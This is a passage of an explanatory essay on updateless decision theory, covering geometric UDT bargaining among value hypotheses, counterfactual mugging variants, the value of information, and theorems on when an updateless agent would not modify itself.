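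For the AI with nosy hypotheses, the fallback is to make whatever humans turn out to value. Geometric UDT rules out making rainbows everywhere because that would produce a gain of 100 under the rainbow hypothesis but a loss of 90 under the puppy hypothesis. The rule has to exclude such losses explicitly because, as a reader pointed out, a policy with two large losses would otherwise have a large positive product.

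The same protection can stop the agent from paying in the original counterfactual mugging. Suppose the fallback is to refuse. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under heads but loses $100 under tails with nothing to offset it, so there is no bargain and the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers the whole fair toss, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 and the agent pays. So whether the agent behaves updatelessly can depend on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses.

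Demski himself raises a more damaging problem. The agent might also have two hypotheses about its values that are exact opposites, such as that a certain statue is worth building and that it is equally worth preventing. Any policy that gives one of them a gain then gives the other an equal loss. A policy that gives neither a loss must give both a gain of 0, so the product of the gains is 0 for A, B and the fallback, and the agent has no reason to choose A or B over doing nothing new. A single opposed pair causes this problem, however unlikely the two hypotheses are. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, as Demski expects to happen often when designers use machine learning to generate hypotheses, no policy can improve on the fallback for some hypotheses without making others worse off. He suggests bargaining only among a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human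 values, but someone would then have to choose the coalition.

### The value of information

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the conflict between learning and updatelessness has no general solution. Letting a fact affect its actions usually helps an agent fit them to its situation. For example, an agent that ignores a digit of π will do worse at some tasks that involve π. But an agent that acts on the fact can also lose the benefits of coordinating with its counterparts in other possible worlds, as happens when Omega uses that digit.

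The game of Chicken has the same structure. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, will never crash. But an opponent who knows this can safely drive straight. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit to driving straight early, before learning much about the other, and if both do so, they will crash.

If an agent knew exactly when it would need the digit, for example to answer a quiz show question, it could use the digit then and ignore it when Omega called. Soto argues that agents rarely know this in advance. They also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on what they had learned.

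Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, unless another agent would punish it simply for knowing something. On his account, an agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. The urn agent supports him, since it made full use of every ball it saw. Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated for a general audience when he described such agents as scared of information. An agent must still use its prior to decide in advance which actions should depend on which information, and agents with different priors will decide differently. So an updateless agent gives up no information that is valuable by its own prior, but if that prior is poor, it may give up a great deal that would have been valuable by a better one.

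### When an updateless agent would leave itself alone

Supporters of UDT often argue that an agent that updates would want to turn itself into one that doesn't. This favours UDT only if an updateless agent wouldn't similarly want to change itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs of when an updateless agent wouldn't.

Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns UDT1.1. It assumes that a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour it produces, not on whether the agent modified itself to produce it. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without one and so has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a UDT1.1 agent chooses everything at once and never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

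UDT1 agents do make separate decisions. The second theorem assumes that such an agent never gets stuck on an inferior policy, as the two numbered copies could. The third theorem replaces this assumption with others about how the agent reasons about itself. The agent knows that its later choices will follow UDT1, but not what they will be, and each self-modification can change its response to only one observation. It must also know how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which is like knowing the strength of your next chess move before you have found it. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong requirement.

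A reader of Demski's 2024 essay doubted that the assumptions would hold in practice. When a person programs an AI to act in a certain way, that decision probably resembles other people's decisions, but when the AI faces the same choice a thousand years later, its decision may resemble only those of other very powerful AIs. The two decisions give different evidence about what others will do, so the earlier agent might not want to leave the choice to the later one. Demski thought one could reasonably assume such differences away, since they concern how an agent decides rather than which policy it follows.

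Even where the theorems apply, they evaluate every policy using the agent's own prior, so an agent whose prior gives half its weight to Lizard World passes the test as easily as one with a sensible prior. *Understanding Trust* recognises a similar danger for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, whose beliefs can be almost anything before they have had time to think. Such an agent should not keep acting on those early beliefs forever.

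To show when an updateless agent would avoid this, Demski and colleagues vary counterfactual mugging again. Omega uses a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Omega then tosses the coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands on one side, or may give the agent $100 if it lands on the other. In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular practice tosses. The best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay if the estimated probability of the losing side is below 10/11.

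In the other version, Omega's chance of giving the $100 equals the agent's probability of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. The winning side has a prior probability of one-half. Being ready to pay after a given set of tosses therefore adds $50 and costs at most $10, each multiplied by that set's probability, so the agent should pay no matter which tosses it sees. UDT1.1 acts on the practice tosses exactly when Omega's prediction takes them into account. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, relying on a result unless it has a definite reason not to, but they have only conjectures about what kind of prior would make it do so.
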